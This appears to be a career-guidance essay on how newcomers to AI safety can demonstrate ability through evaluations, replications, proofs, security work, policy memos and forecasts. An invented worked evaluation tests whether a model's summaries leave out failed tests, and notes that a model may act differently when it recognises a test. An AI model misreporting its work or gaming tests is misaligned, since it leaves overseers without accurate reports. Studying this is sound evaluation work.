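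Being on arXiv also distinguishes a paper less than it used to. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as in September 2024 and four times as many as in September 2016. AI tools helped drive the increase. On 1 October, arXiv began limiting how many papers one person may submit, initially to two a month according to the blogger telescoper (2026). The limit hardly affects a newcomer with one careful paper, but careless use of AI is a more serious risk. *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (Times Higher Education) describes a policy under which authors who leave unchecked AI output in a paper face a one-year ban, and afterwards must get each paper through peer review before arXiv will take it.

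Conferences and journals are slower. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Machine learning researchers have largely given up journals for preprints, and by the time a conference meets, many have already seen its most important papers on social media. An unknown author with few followers doesn't get that early attention, and the reviewers may be the only experts obliged to read the whole paper.

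### The name on the paper

Readers judge the same work differently when they know who wrote it. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) showed this with a single finance paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, wrote the paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university who had 42 citations. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it. In the main comparison, the invitation named neither author, and the manuscript showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name.

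| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Reviewers who saw Inoua's name were even less likely than those who saw no name to agree that the data supported the conclusions. Reviewers were probably not trying to win Smith's favour, because he would never learn who had written the reviews. Huber and colleagues think that reviewers assumed a famous economist's paper was good.

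Researchers who accepted an invitation naming Inoua, the unknown author, judged the paper more gently. The disadvantage compared with fully anonymous review shrank and was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage remained. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that fame helps than that obscurity hurts, though it used only one paper and one extremely famous author.

Tomkins and colleagues tested how authors' names and affiliations affect reviewers, using 500 papers submitted to a computer science conference. They randomly split the reviewers into two groups and gave each paper two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. For papers of similar quality, as judged by the reviewers who saw no names, seeing a famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63. A top university multiplied them by 1.58 and a top technology company by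 2.10. A paper with a one-in-five chance of a favourable review would have about a one-in-three chance if reviewers could see it came from Google or Microsoft. But reviewers partly chose which papers to read, so the two groups may have differed in their interest in a given paper. Shah (2023), in *The role of author identities in peer review*, notes that other researchers have raised concerns about the experiment's design and statistics.

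Other evidence suggests that newcomers to a venue are at a disadvantage, even if they are experienced elsewhere. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* (Seeber and Bacchelli, 2017) examined 21,535 papers from 71 computer science conferences. Conferences that showed reviewers the authors' names published a smaller share of papers by people new to that conference, especially people who had published a lot elsewhere. This is only a correlation, but it matches the complaints of mid-career professionals who try to move into AI safety.

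An author's country seems to matter less than fame. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* describes a survey of 899 American public health professors who rated research summaries with altered affiliations. A rich-country affiliation made them more likely to recommend one of the four summaries to a colleague, but the results for the other three were inconclusive. The affiliation made no clear difference to how strong they thought the evidence was. Hiding names seemed to hurt some outsiders in an early experiment by Rebecca Blank, who randomly assigned 1,498 economics papers to named or anonymous review. According to Tomkins and colleagues' summary, foreign authors and authors outside academia did better when reviewers could see who they were.

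### What an unknown author can do about it

Using a name as evidence can be rational. In the earlier example, the artifact that raises the probability from 5 to 34 percent for a stranger would raise it from 30 to 81 percent for someone a colleague had already described as promising. An employer choosing a person can reasonably combine the artifact with the colleague's opinion. A reviewer, however, must judge whether the data support the conclusions, and the answer does not depend on who wrote the paper. Defenders of named review reply that a good record is useful when a proof or experiment is too hard to check fully. If they are right, reputation matters most where checking is most difficult, and unknown authors gain more than famous ones from work that readers can verify quickly.

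Anonymous review can help them too, although the anonymity often fails. Shah cites a study of the 2019 NeurIPS conference (formerly NIPS), where just over half of the submissions were on arXiv and 21 percent of those had been seen by at least one reviewer. At two other leading conferences, more than a third of reviewers searched online for the papers they were judging. But partial anonymity still has some effect. When a group of physics journals let authors choose whether to hide their names, the acceptance rate for less prestigious authors rose by 5.6 percent.

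Hiding names only at the start may be enough. At a 2023 theoretical computer science conference, Shah revealed authors' names to reviewers after they had submitted their scores, then let them revise those scores. Reviewers changed only 32 of the 451 scores analysed, and the changes did not significantly favour higher-ranked institutions. An employer could likewise read and score work samples before opening the CVs.

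Newcomers therefore have to choose when to post a paper. Posting it immediately starts a public record and lets employers find it, but reviewers may also find it and see an unfamiliar name. Waiting until anonymous review is over avoids that risk and, if the conference accepts the paper, gives the author an endorsement that later readers will recognise. The delay is at least three months, which may be too long for someone applying for jobs now.

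## What can people aiming at research, evaluations or engineering show?

Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor, chooses fellows largely by having applicants do a small piece of research. He leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models to find out why they behave as they do. Applicants choose an interpretability problem, work on it for about 12 hours (20 at most) and send him a write-up of what they learned. They may spend up to two more hours writing a summary, and general study beforehand doesn't count towards the 20-hour limit.

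Nanda's ideal application is one he learns something new from. The applicant states a hypothesis about how a model works, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains the hypothesis and evidence clearly. Nanda looks for technical skill, scepticism and "taste", which in this field means choosing good problems and sensible next steps. Applicants can send interpretability work they have already done, but he holds it to a higher standard.

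He strongly recommends using AI for the task, including for coding and writing, because he wants to know how well people do research with the tools they would normally use. They are still responsible for the quality of the result, and he rejects write-ups that read like careless AI output.

The task only gets people to the next stage. For the round that led to research in January 2026, Nanda offered about 32 applicants a paid five-week online phase, with three part-time weeks of preparation and two full-time weeks of research in pairs. He planned to fill about eight places in the 12-week in-person programme, largely based on the results of those two weeks of research. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gives the same approximate numbers for the summer 2026 round.

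MATS's current page on Neel Nanda's stream, *Neel Nanda*, doesn't give the number of applicants, so applicants can't work out their odds of getting into the stream. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) reports that MATS accepts about 4 to 7 percent of applicants across all its streams and that about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026.

Nanda's four most recent cohorts as of August 2025 included 33 people. Thirteen were master's students, doctoral students, recent PhDs or postdocs in machine learning. The other 20 were seven undergraduates, five former software engineers, three independent researchers, two quantitative traders, a doctoral student in physics, a neuroscience postdoc and a former entrepreneur. In one cohort, five of the eight fellows had almost no interpretability experience. People without the usual training can get in, but it's impossible to tell whether they have an equal chance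 without knowing who applied. Nanda calls his assessments very noisy.

Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's leaders, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that MATS likes this kind of task best because it is closest to the actual research. But it is harder to run, so other streams rely more on coding tests and other indirect measures. Kidd still advises people to have trusted references as well as a finished piece of research.

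An applicant who got into the stream run by OpenAI's safety team describes the more usual route in *My MATS 11.0 application experience*. Their CV showed no machine learning, but it listed three papers in mathematics and automated planning, one with a well-known co-author, and an internship at a large technology company. They took two 90-minute tests and spent 20 to 25 hours writing about 4,500 words for nine streams, eight of which rejected them. They believe one of these essays got them the interview. A similar number of hours on Nanda's task would have left them with research they could show to others.

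Some of Nanda's unsuccessful applicants still benefit from their work. In one round, five people who reached only the online phase found other MATS mentors as a result. Arthur Conmy, who works for Nanda at Google DeepMind, plans to interview people from the sprint whom Nanda doesn't take, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*. Most people can do the online phase without moving or getting a visa, but it is hard to combine with a full-time job, and most of its optional events are late at night for people in Asia.

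### Choosing a project

Most newcomers have no mentor to read their work and must choose a project themselves. The times and costs below are rough estimates for someone who already has the basic skills.

| Work | Skill it shows | What it leaves unseen | Time | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small evaluation | Turning a worry about AI into a measurement | Ability to build large, reliable systems | 40–80 hours | Usually under $50 |
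| Contribution to shared code | Working to other people's standards | Choice of a worthwhile question | 10–100 hours | Free to about $100 |
| Replication | Careful experiments and fault-finding | Originality | Two weeks to several months | Free to about $1,000 |
| Written theoretical argument | Reasoning from clear assumptions | Ability to test the idea | 20–100 hours | None |
| Machine-checked proof | Precision | Whether the theorem matters | Days to months | A laptop |
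| Confirmed bug-bounty report | Finding and explaining a real flaw | Ability to build and run defences | Unpredictable | Usually a laptop |
| Security competition | Solving set problems quickly | Persistence, and often each team member's share | A weekend to a few weeks | Usually a laptop |

Computing power is a smaller obstacle than newcomers may fear. MATS offers technical fellows in its winter 2027 cohort a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month, but Kidd found that most fellows spent far less than an earlier budget of $12,000 each. He thinks interpretability researchers can do excellent work on freely downloadable models that are slightly behind the best ones. Research on how weaker systems can supervise stronger ones benefits more from access to the newest models.

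### An evaluation, step by step

The example here, a test of whether a model reports failures, is invented, including all its results.

An evaluation starts with a threat model, an account of who could be harmed and how. Suppose a company has AI agents repair its software overnight, and a manager reads only the agents' summaries in the morning. If a summary leaves out a failed test, the company may release faulty software. An applicant could therefore measure how often a model's summaries correctly state whether any test failed.

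The task set has 200 logs of software jobs, which the applicant presents to the model as records of its own work. In 100 of the logs, one test failed, and in the other 100 every test passed. Without the successful jobs, a program that always reported a failure would get full marks.

A summary gets one point if it correctly states whether a test failed, and no points if it is wrong or leaves this out. A second AI model applies this rule. To check the model's scoring, the applicant scores 50 summaries by hand before seeing its scores. The two sets of scores match on 48 summaries.

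The model scores 160 out of 200, or 80 percent, which is hard to interpret without a baseline. A program that always reports success would score 50 percent. Two programmers who summarise 40 of the logs get 38 right, or 95 percent. The task is therefore fair, and the model does worse than a careful person.

The next step is to estimate the uncertainty, since another 200 logs would have given a slightly different score. The usual 95 percent interval for a proportion p measured on n items is

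p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

The square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200 is about 0.028, which gives a margin of about 5.5 points on either side of the 80 percent score. The model's true score probably lies between 74.5 and 85.5 percent.

This formula works badly for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations whose true scores they knew. With 100 items, the formula's 95 percent intervals contained the true score only 92.5 percent of the time. If a model gets 20 out of 20, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if a perfect score were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which free software can calculate. The Wilson interval runs from 84 to 100 percent for 20 out of 20, and from 73.9 to 85.0 percent for the 200 logs, where the choice of formula hardly matters.

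Related items make the result less precise. If the applicant had written 40 logs and reworded each to make five versions, a model that got one version wrong would probably get the others wrong too. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions, the interval widens by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.5), or 1.73, to about plus or minus 9.6 points. *evalci* (2026), which describes a free tool for these calculations, cites work in which accounting for repeated answers to the same item could more than triple the standard error.

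Suppose a newer model scores 84 percent on the same 200 logs, four points above the older model. If the applicant treats the two scores as unrelated, the gap has an interval of plus or minus 7.5 points and could easily be chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing the models question by question instead. If only the newer model is right on ten logs, only the older one is right on two, and they do equally well on the rest, the interval for the gap shrinks to plus or minus 3.4 points, so it no longer includes zero.

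A failure analysis of the 40 wrong summaries then shows that the model missed a failed test in 34 and reported a failure that had not happened in six. It caught only 66 of the 100 failures, so the manager would not hear about roughly a third of them. This is worse than "80 percent" suggests. It is also less certain, because an estimate from 100 logs has an interval of about nine points either way.

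The applicant also notices that in 29 of the 34 missed cases, the failed test was in the middle of a long log. The model may have overlooked these failures rather than hidden them. To find out, the applicant moves each failure to the end of its log and reruns the 29 logs. The model now reports 25 of the 29 failures. A reader learns more about the applicant's judgement from this short follow-up than from the main score, because someone less careful would have claimed that the model deceives its users.

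The results support a claim about missed failures in long logs, but not a general claim about honesty, because the applicant tested one model on artificial logs of work it had not done. A model might report differently on its own mistakes, or behave better because it recognised a test.

Finally, the applicant explains how to rerun everything. They publish the logs, code, prompts, exact model version, settings and date, a single command that repeats the test, and an estimate of what it costs to run. They also include every raw summary and its mark, because companies retire old models and a reader may be unable to generate the summaries again.

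A hiring manager can check the arithmetic, read a few summaries and ask why the applicant made a particular choice. The project doesn't show whether the applicant could run hundreds of AI agents at once, which is a large part of the work at some testing organisations. Anthropic and other employers use their own tests to assess engineering skill.

### Contributing to shared code

Inspect Evals is a public collection of evaluations that researchers can run on almost any model. The evaluations use *Inspect*, a free framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the collection. Until May 2026, outsiders could add evaluations to it, which was one of the clearest ways for a software engineer to do useful AI safety work in public.

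*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how the maintainers handled these contributions. Groups of five to ten volunteers spent five weeks turning published evaluations into working code. Each volunteer wrote a plan, and a project manager and another volunteer reviewed both the plan and the code. The code also had to meet the requirements in *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* (Black, Arbeid and colleagues), which include building evaluations with Inspect. To check their evaluations, volunteers ran leading models on them and tried to match the published scores to within 5 percent.

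Matching the published score was sometimes only weak evidence that the code was correct. To save money, contributors often ran only 10 to 20 percent of an evaluation, or capped spending at $100. For a 200-item evaluation, 10 to 20 percent is 20 to 40 items, so a score of 80 percent would have a margin of error of 12 to 18 points. Correct code could miss the published score by far more than 5 percent, and faulty code could match it by luck. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend better ways of choosing which items to run.

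A maintainer's acceptance meant that the code ran, met written standards and had survived criticism. It was much weaker evidence that the evaluation measured anything important, since someone else had usually designed it. In a 2025 funding request for *Inspect Evals*, Arcadia Impact, which then ran the project, reported that users distrusted some of the evaluations enough to repeat the quality checks themselves.

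Code accepted into Inspect Evals may not all be the contributor's own. The project's *Technical Contribution Guide* allows reviewers to edit a contribution directly, and allows contributors to use AI agents to write code if a person reviews and tests it. But contributors have to write their own replies to human reviewers, so those replies are better evidence of what a contributor understands than the code is.

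Contributing did bring some people to the maintainers' attention. Matt Fisher, a Melbourne engineer with 20 years' experience, joined as a volunteer in July 2024 and by January 2025 was the project's main senior engineer, working under contract. *Fit testing AI benchmarking* describes a smaller success by a former iPhone software engineer. With help from an AI coding tool, they turned another group's test of moral reasoning into code that the maintainers accepted within three weeks. The reviewer later commented on the post that the team's developers work remotely, so a job there wouldn't require moving to London, but was unsure whether the team was hiring. The former iPhone engineer suspected that adding an evaluation was among the easier tasks and that maintaining the framework would be harder.

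This route narrowed on 8 May 2026, when Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations because its maintainers could no longer check every submission thoroughly and keep more than 120 evaluations working together. *About the Register* explains that authors now keep an evaluation in their own repository and submit a short file that points to it. Automated checks, including a review by Anthropic's Claude, confirm that links work and that the description matches the code, and screen for duplicates and security problems. The project publishes guidance on making evaluations valid, but authors don't have to follow it to be listed.

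By late November 2026, the maintainers were accepting changes to existing code only from people they had already approved, according to *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (Inspect Evals, 2026). Everyone else could report a problem and upload records that demonstrated it. An employer who sees "Inspect Evals" on a CV should therefore check what the person did and when. Before May 2026, an accepted evaluation had usually been through a demanding human review, whereas a listing since then shows little more than that the code appears to run and matches its author's description. The register is still fairer to unknown designers in one respect, because it has no rule against evaluations that an individual designed and nobody else has published or adopted. The old process generally turned those away.

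codenote's *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* reports that the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, now closes uninvited contributions without reading them because reviewing them had become a bottleneck. Newcomers can avoid wasted work by checking a project's current rules before writing any code. One alternative is *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a community repository that collects results from many evaluations. It accepts conflicting results and records the discrepancy, so a newcomer who gets an unexpected score can publish it where other researchers will look.

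### Repeating other people's experiments

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that for a first interpretability project, newcomers should find a paper that interests them, replicate it and then extend it. He said a free online notebook provides enough computing power to start. He thinks people learn more from a series of very small projects than from reading 20 papers before they try anything.

Replication has long been a way into technical AI safety. In the late 2010s, many newcomers reproduced papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) describes Matthew Rahtz's attempt to reproduce an experiment that trained an AI agent on people's choices between short clips of its behaviour. It took him about eight months and $850 of computing. Mistakes in this kind of code often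 cause no error message, only an agent that learns badly, so finishing a replication showed patience in tracing faults.

The results were also unstable. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues found that the same algorithm could perform very differently when they changed only the random numbers it started from. A newcomer whose replication worked once might have been lucky, so several runs with different random numbers were much better evidence. AI tools can now write most of the code for a simple replication, so finishing one shows less than it did in 2018, but explaining why a result failed to replicate still takes judgement.

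Newcomers can find plenty of results to explain. Abbas and colleagues report that evaluations quite often fail to match their published scores because authors leave out details such as the exact model settings. Someone who tracks down the missing detail helps everyone who uses the evaluation. Nanda describes publishing evidence for a hypothesis about how a model worked. A second paper found that he was partly right but had missed important things, and a third corrected both papers. He believes the third, though he isn't entirely sure.

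Finding no effect is useful only if the experiment could have detected one. Suppose a paper reports that adding a warning to the instructions raises a model's score from 80 to 90 percent, and a newcomer finds no difference. If they tested 20 items with the warning and 20 different items without it, the confidence interval for the difference is about 25 points either way, so the original claim could still be true. With 400 items in each group, the interval is about 5.5 points either way, which rules out a ten-point improvement under those conditions.

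The newcomer also has to show that the set-up works. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes several safeguards that are useful for a negative result. The experimenter compares a model with itself, which should show no difference, and includes a change with a known effect, which the test should detect. They also decide before the experiment how small a difference would count as no difference. A newcomer who takes these steps can report a finding, such as "the effect is smaller than six points in this model". If they could only write "it didn't work for me", a reader could put that down to a mistake in the code.

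### Arguments and proofs

People aiming at theoretical research can show a written argument, a mathematical proof or both. In a good written argument, the author makes one claim, lists the assumptions behind it, works through a small example and answers the best objection they can find. Assessing the argument takes an expert's time, and two experts may disagree. Kidd warns that few organisations look to hire people whose main strength is new ideas, partly because anyone very good at producing them already has a reputation and often leads a team.

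A machine-checked proof reduces the need for an expert to check it. The author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the ones before. If the program accepts the proof, a stranger doesn't have to trust the author's algebra.

The proof checker can't check whether the theorem means what its author says it means. Suppose a newcomer proves that any AI system satisfying conditions A and B will allow people to switch it off. If no system can satisfy both conditions, the theorem is true but useless, and the checker will still accept it. The author can prevent this by describing a simple system that satisfies both conditions and proving that it does. They should also explain each formal definition in ordinary words, because a definition of "allow people to switch it off" may not account for a system that disables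 the switch beforehand.

AI models can now write difficult proofs in Lean, so a finished proof is weak evidence that its author could have found it unaided. The choice of theorem and definitions is better evidence of the author's ability. An interviewer can test the author's understanding by asking what would happen if one of the theorem's conditions were removed.

### Security work with a public record

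AI companies want security skills, and the security profession has well-established ways for strangers to prove they have them. In a bug bounty, an organisation invites outsiders to look for flaws in its systems and pays for those it confirms. It publishes rules about which systems people may test and how, and testing outside those rules may be illegal. The finder reports a flaw privately, and once staff have confirmed and fixed it, they may credit the finder in a public notice. Many confirmed flaws also receive a CVE number, which identifies them in an international public catalogue.

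A credited report is excellent evidence, because the organisation had good reason to check the flaw carefully. But months of searching may turn up nothing, someone else may report the same flaw first, and some organisations never let the finder discuss it. Applicants should count only confirmed reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bounty after seven years and more than $100,000 in payments. By then, Danjou writes in *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests*, they could confirm fewer than 5 percent of the reports they received.

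Public competitions are more predictable. In a "capture the flag" contest, organisers build practice systems and hide a short piece of text in each. Teams earn points for each text they find, and a public scoreboard shows their totals and ranks. Some AI companies and research groups also run contests in which people try to make a model break its rules in a controlled setting. Judges confirm each success, and the organisers publish a ranking of the entrants.

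A rank needs context to be useful. An employer learns far more from "twelfth of 900 teams, in a team of four, and I solved three of our 17 problems" than from "top 2 percent". Many organisers let teams publish explanations of their solutions after a contest, and a clear explanation is also evidence that the applicant can teach colleagues. However, contest problems always have a solution, and someone else has already decided they are worth solving. A security engineer at an AI company spends much of their time deciding which of many possible weaknesses to fix first and persuading busy colleagues to change how they work.

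## What can people aiming at policy, operations or communications show?

Employers hiring for operations, programme management and similar jobs disagree on what they are looking for. In 2026, two professionals trying to move into such jobs asked roughly 20 AI safety organisations how they hire generalists. Twelve replied, and the study draws on seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written response. Most participants worked in fieldbuilding or governance, so the study provides little evidence about technical organisations.

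Four participants said they usually hired through a personal connection, and all but one of the others implied it. Open hiring rounds often brought in few applicants, or applicants who knew too little about the field. One small research organisation, which had just filled its operations vacancy through a referral, reported no shortage.

Some employers put commitment to the mission first because they can teach a new colleague about AI safety but can't easily make them care about it. Others put professional skill first. They reason that anyone willing to accept the field's pay and uncertain prospects probably cares already, and that too much screening for commitment drives away good people. Applicants usually can't tell which kind of employer they are writing to. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a follow-up by the same two professionals, describes one applicant who kept reframing the same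 experience to suit the quality each organisation seemed to prefer.

The closest thing to a consensus was that a work test is the best evidence that someone can do an operations job. Employers on both sides of the argument about commitment relied on one. But a test is only useful if it resembles the job, and in one case reported in the follow-up, the test measured different skills from those the job description centred on. At another organisation, candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously relevant background did well by prioritising, being thorough and using independent judgement.

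The participant with the most direct hiring experience named a different signal, previous work at a nonprofit. People with that background already know about legal compliance and funding cycles. This is one person's opinion, but it is encouraging for someone like an administrator at a health charity in Lagos, who may have years of this experience and no AI safety contacts.

The two people who wrote the study had a stake in finding a problem, because they were paying for their own attempts to enter the field and had started with the idea of creating a fellowship for generalists. They acknowledge this and call their findings directional. The follow-up added 18 experienced professionals and seven organisation leaders or recruitment specialists. Most of the professionals came forward because of the first article, so they were probably more likely than others to share its complaints.

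### Nowhere to be tested

Kairos and Constellation made a related argument in April 2026. They counted about 20 research fellowships and only seven for other kinds of work. A junior researcher can progress from a course to a fellowship to a job, but organisations won't give an untested generalist an important role, and generalists have few places to be tested. They say a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research vacancy may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom zero to five have the commitment, knowledge of the field and general competence the employer requires.

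These figures come from the two organisations' own experience and from anecdotes. Both organisations had an interest in the conclusion because they were about to launch the Generator Residency, a programme for generalists. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review that draws partly on five interviews with senior operations professionals, also describes the routes into the field as strongly oriented towards research.

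The gap is a little smaller than the count suggests, because Kairos and Constellation classed the fellowships at GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) as research, but both now have an applied track. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists past projects that included organising a series of events, planning an organisation's outreach and brand, designing training for policymakers and automating office work. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* mentions running workshops and helping to assess grant applications. However, neither track helps complete beginners much, since GovAI expects its most promising applicants to have relevant professional experience and IAPS recommends its applied track to people who already have skills from a neighbouring field.

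Readers of the April argument mainly disputed how much a generalist needs to know about AI safety. Kairos and Constellation distinguish "hard" operations, such as finance and law, from "soft" operations, such as programme management. They think outside professionals can usually do hard operations without knowing the field, but not soft operations. A reader who does soft operations at a think tank covering dozens of subjects replied that a good programme manager can learn a new field in two or three weeks, and that management skills take much longer to teach. One of the argument's authors answered that programme managers at small organisations make strategic decisions every week, and that newcomers may need months to understand the field's priorities well enough to make those decisions.

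The participants in the generalist study split in the same way over research managers. One organisation had hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience, who learned enough within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. This shows that such a hire can work, but not how often. Someone applying to run payroll can probably rely on their professional record, but an applicant for a job running a fellowship should choose a project that also shows they understand what the fellowship is for.

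In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, describes spending six months treating paid work as a side project while redesigning websites for two AI safety groups without pay. By June, Marais had promising leads but no contract. A reader objected that nobody would have to do this if the field were desperate for generalists, so the shortage must be of highly skilled ones.

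Ben West, who was hiring generalists at the time, replied that it is hard to say so in an advertisement. Asking for a "senior" person puts off talented young people. Asking for anyone who can do a task mostly tests applicants' self-confidence, and asking for people who have already done it excludes those whose experience is slightly different. West could ask trusted contacts to recommend highly skilled people, but then would never hire from outside that circle. A good work sample could help because it lets the employer judge the skill without relying on the applicant's confidence or a contact's recommendation.

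The hard part is knowing what to make. In a comment on the April argument, Khvostov distinguished generalists from "legible generalists" and asked for concrete examples of proof for each path.

### Three kinds of policy document

Policy skills are the easiest of these to demonstrate, since much of the job is writing documents that a stranger can read. The USC Libraries guide explains that a policy memo, unlike an academic paper, gives a particular group of readers the reasons for choosing a course of action rather than reporting new knowledge.

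Mike Firestone, a senior official in the Boston mayor's office, says in Harvard Kennedy School's *Insight from Mike Firestone, Chief of Policy and Strategic Planning* that a good memo is about two pages long and makes clear which decision is needed, why it is needed now and what will happen next if the reader agrees. It keeps background brief and puts supporting reports in an attachment. Duke University's *Writing Memos* (2024) adds that a memo should start with its main conclusion and use informative headings so that a busy reader can skim it.

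In a hypothetical example, a national energy regulator is revising its accident-reporting rules and has to decide what to do about AI systems that help run power stations. A newcomer could write about this in three ways.

A **decision memo** to the head of the regulator would begin by recommending that the 12 largest power companies report serious AI failures within 72 hours. It would explain that the regulator will settle its rules in March and not reopen them for five years. Then it would compare the alternatives. Voluntary reporting is cheaper, but companies have reasons to keep quiet. A 30-day limit would allow better investigation, but the reports would come too late to warn other companies using the same software. The memo would acknowledge that it leaves out small companies because they lack the staff to report so quickly, and it would name the team that should draft the rule. A reader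 can see within minutes whether the writer found a real decision and dealt with its drawbacks, which a memo calling for "robust oversight" would not show.

A **response to a government consultation** answers questions that officials have asked. Suppose a regulator publishes a draft rule on reporting AI failures, invites comments from anyone, and asks whether its definition of "serious failure" is clear. A newcomer points out that the draft covers only failures that cut off power, so a company wouldn't have to report an AI system that gave a dangerous instruction if an engineer caught it in time. They propose replacement wording and estimate how many extra reports it would produce. Governments often publish responses, so an unknown writer can get a dated public record of their work without an editor's approval. Publication alone doesn't show that the work is good. It is better evidence if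 the final rule adopts the proposed wording, though other people may have suggested the same change.

A **legislative analysis** explains what a bill would require and of whom, who would check compliance, and what would happen to those who didn't comply. Suppose a bill places duties on the "operators" of power stations. By comparing it with existing law, the analyst finds that "operator" excludes a software company that runs a station's AI system remotely, and suggests an amendment. The reader can check this against the clause. The analysis shows careful reading but not political judgement, unless it also considers who would oppose the amendment. IAPS lists reviewing draft legislation among its fellows' possible tasks.

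Length is a poor measure of any of these. In Horizon Launchpad's *How to shape policy from outside government*, Todd Moss complains about people who describe their impact by saying they published a 75-page report. What matters is who used the report and for what. A newcomer can add a line to a memo saying which official read it and what they did next, or that nobody has replied yet.

### What policy fellowships ask applicants to do

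Policy fellowships generally want applicants to show that they can write to a set brief. The table includes two programmes run by Horizon, which helps people with technical and other expertise move into US policy work. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes Horizon's full-time fellowship, and La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) describes the online programme.

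| Programme | What applicants do |
|---|---|
| GovAI Winter Fellowship 2027 | Written application and a 20-minute automated reasoning test, then a paid remote work test, then an interview and reference checks |
| IAPS AI Policy Fellowship, spring 2027 | Application, then a written task and a short recorded interview, then a live interview |
| Horizon Fellowship 2027 | Written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test |
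| Horizon Career Accelerator 2026 | CV and answers of up to 200 words, then possibly an interview, a brief paid work test and reference checks |

None of them lists a portfolio as a separate stage, so a published memo is mainly useful as practice for the test and as something to mention in the application. The order of the stages also matters to people without contacts, because GovAI checks references only at the end, after they have had a chance to do well in the work test. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025* lists a written submission, a work test and an interview, and doesn't mention a reasoning test or reference checks.

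Horizon has tried to reduce the influence of names. According to PCDN's *Horizon Career Accelerator 2025*, Horizon graded application materials blind and paid applicants for a work test of up to three hours, although it also asked for two referees' contact details at the start.

Other programmes allow more time. One of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) science-policy fellowships gives applicants a week to write a one-page memo. In AAAS's *STPF application 5 tips writing one page memo*, a successful applicant advises people to write about something they know well rather than guess what the committee wants to hear. A nurse, for example, might do better with a memo on AI in hospital triage than with one on computer chip exports.

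The criteria vary too. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* emphasises strong reasoning and clear, concise writing. IAPS looks above all for good judgement and an aptitude for understanding the implications of AI. It considers strong writing a major advantage but doesn't require it, because some fellows won't do research.

A self-chosen piece can still help replace a missing credential. The *2026 Horizon Fellowship* listing accepts policy writing or deep self-study, as well as courses and jobs, as ways to show expertise in a technology. Brundage, who was managing an AI policy team in industry when he wrote *FAQs and general advice on AI policy*, treats degrees as one possible signal of persistence and skill. He assumes that graduates in many subjects can write reasonably well. Someone without such a degree doesn't benefit from that assumption, so a well-written memo helps them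 more. Horizon Launchpad suggests that interns in Washington aim to leave with at least one solid writing sample.

### A forecasting record

Judgement is hard to assess from a memo, because years may pass before anyone knows whether its advice was right. Forecasts can be checked sooner. The forecaster gives the probability that something will happen by a certain date, and a public website records the forecast and later scores it.

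The Brier score is a common measure of forecast accuracy. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. Here a newcomer and a public AI forecaster answer the same five invented questions.

| Event | Newcomer | AI | Happened? | Newcomer's error | AI's error |
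|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator publishes its draft rule by March | 90% | 95% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Parliament debates the AI bill by June | 70% | 80% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Minister resigns by May | 20% | 10% | No | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Second company signs the testing agreement | 60% | 50% | No | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Court strikes down the existing rules | 10% | 5% | No | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| **Brier score** | | | | **0.102** | **0.061** |

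The newcomer scored much better than someone guessing 50 percent on every question would have, but worse than the AI. Five questions are far too few to draw a conclusion from. If the second company had signed, the newcomer's score would have been 0.062, practically the same as the AI's. Scores on different questions also aren't comparable, because anyone can get an excellent score by predicting that unlikely things won't happen. A credible record therefore covers many questions, includes every forecast the person made, and compares them with other people's forecasts made on the same questions at the same time.

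According to AFP, AI systems took the top two places in September 2026 in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. A good score from 2026 may therefore show only that someone copied a good AI forecast. A long record from before AI systems were this good is better evidence of a person's own ability.

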